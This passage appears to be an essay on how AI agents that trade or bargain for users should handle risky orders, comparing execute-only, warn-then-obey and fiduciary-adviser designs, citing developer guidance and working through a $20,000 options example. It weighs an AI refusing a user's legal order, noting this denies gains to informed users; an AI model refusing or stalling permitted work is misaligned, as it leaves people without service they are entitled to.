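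*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that bargain on a person's behalf, separates loyalty from wisdom. An AI agent breaches loyalty if it commits the user to terms worse than the user's current limit. If the user is willing to pay $900 for a bicycle that usually sells for $500, paying $850 is not a breach. This is close to the rule in agency law, but it doesn't address whether the AI agent should first have told the user the usual price.

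### What developers tell their models about risky choices

Anthropic's constitution, a January 2026 document describing how its Claude models should behave, lets Claude voice concern about a user's decision while respecting the user's right to make it. It also tells Claude to weigh a user's welfare against their autonomy, and generally favour autonomy, when they want help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves.

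The February 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's guide to how its models should behave, takes a similar approach. If a request seems to conflict with the user's longer-term goals, the model should briefly point this out. Once the user understands the concern, the model should respect the user's decision.

Both companies' guidance is close to the duty to warn that Black and Gross want for stockbrokers. But the documents describe intended behaviour, which is different from promising users compensation if a model fails to warn them.

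Other companies can also influence whether the user gets a warning. Riedl and Desai point out that the same version of the Model Spec ranks instructions from the platform and the developer above those from the user. If a broker built a trading service on the model and told it not to discuss risk, a user who wanted warnings might not get them unless another rule overrode the broker's instruction.

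### One order, three designs

A provider could build an AI agent to handle the $20,000 order in three ways. Suppose the options have a 10% chance of paying $100,000 and otherwise pay nothing. The same company provides the AI agent and the brokerage account and has not excluded its liability.

| Design | Who decides | What the AI agent tells the user | Who bears the loss if the options expire worthless |
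| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Execute only | The user | The details of the order and confirmation that it has gone through | The user |
| Warn, then obey | The user, after the warning | That all $20,000 could be gone in a month, with a question about whether to continue | The user, if the warning was clear. Otherwise the company, if a proper warning would have stopped the order |
| Act as a fiduciary adviser | The user, unless the company refuses the order | A recommendation based on the user's finances and aims | The user, if he or she rejects sound advice. The company, if it recommended the trade without good reason |

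**Execute only.** The AI agent checks that the order is clear and within its authority, then places it. The company must still carry out the order properly, so it would bear the loss if the agent bought the wrong options.

This design suits an experienced trader. It is risky for a novice who has seen options only in a social media post, because nothing in the process would reveal a misunderstanding.

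Under a warn-then-obey approach, the AI agent pauses and sends a message to the user's phone: "These options expire on 15 January. If the share price is below $60 then, you will lose the full $20,000. You told me this is all your savings. Do you still want to buy them?" If the user says yes, the AI agent places the order. It does not keep asking or delay in the hope that the user will give up.

The AI agent must wait for an answer even if the user has turned off approvals for ordinary trades, unless the user has already waived the warning for trades of a similar kind and size.

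An AI agent acting as a fiduciary adviser asks about the user's income, debts and plans, and learns that the user has no other savings and will need $6,000 for a rent deposit in March. It recommends against the trade and might suggest keeping the savings in cash and risking no more than $500 on options.

The word "fiduciary" can be misleading here, because even an agent who only executes orders owes loyalty. This design differs by adding a duty to advise, which makes the company responsible for the quality of its recommendation.

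If the user rejects the advice, the company could place the order anyway, as UK pension advisers may for an insistent client, or refuse. An open and immediate refusal leaves the user free to go to another broker, provided that the company had not already agreed to place such orders. But if every provider adopted the literal reading of Warner's draft, the user might have no other AI agent to use.

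Suppose 1,000 users give this order. If the company places all the orders, about 900 users lose $20,000 each and 100 gain $80,000 each, for a net loss of $10 million. If a warning persuades 200 typical users to cancel, it prevents about $2 million of that loss. Refusing every order prevents the whole $10 million loss, but it also denies $80,000 to each of the 100 users who would have won, some of whom fully understood the bet.
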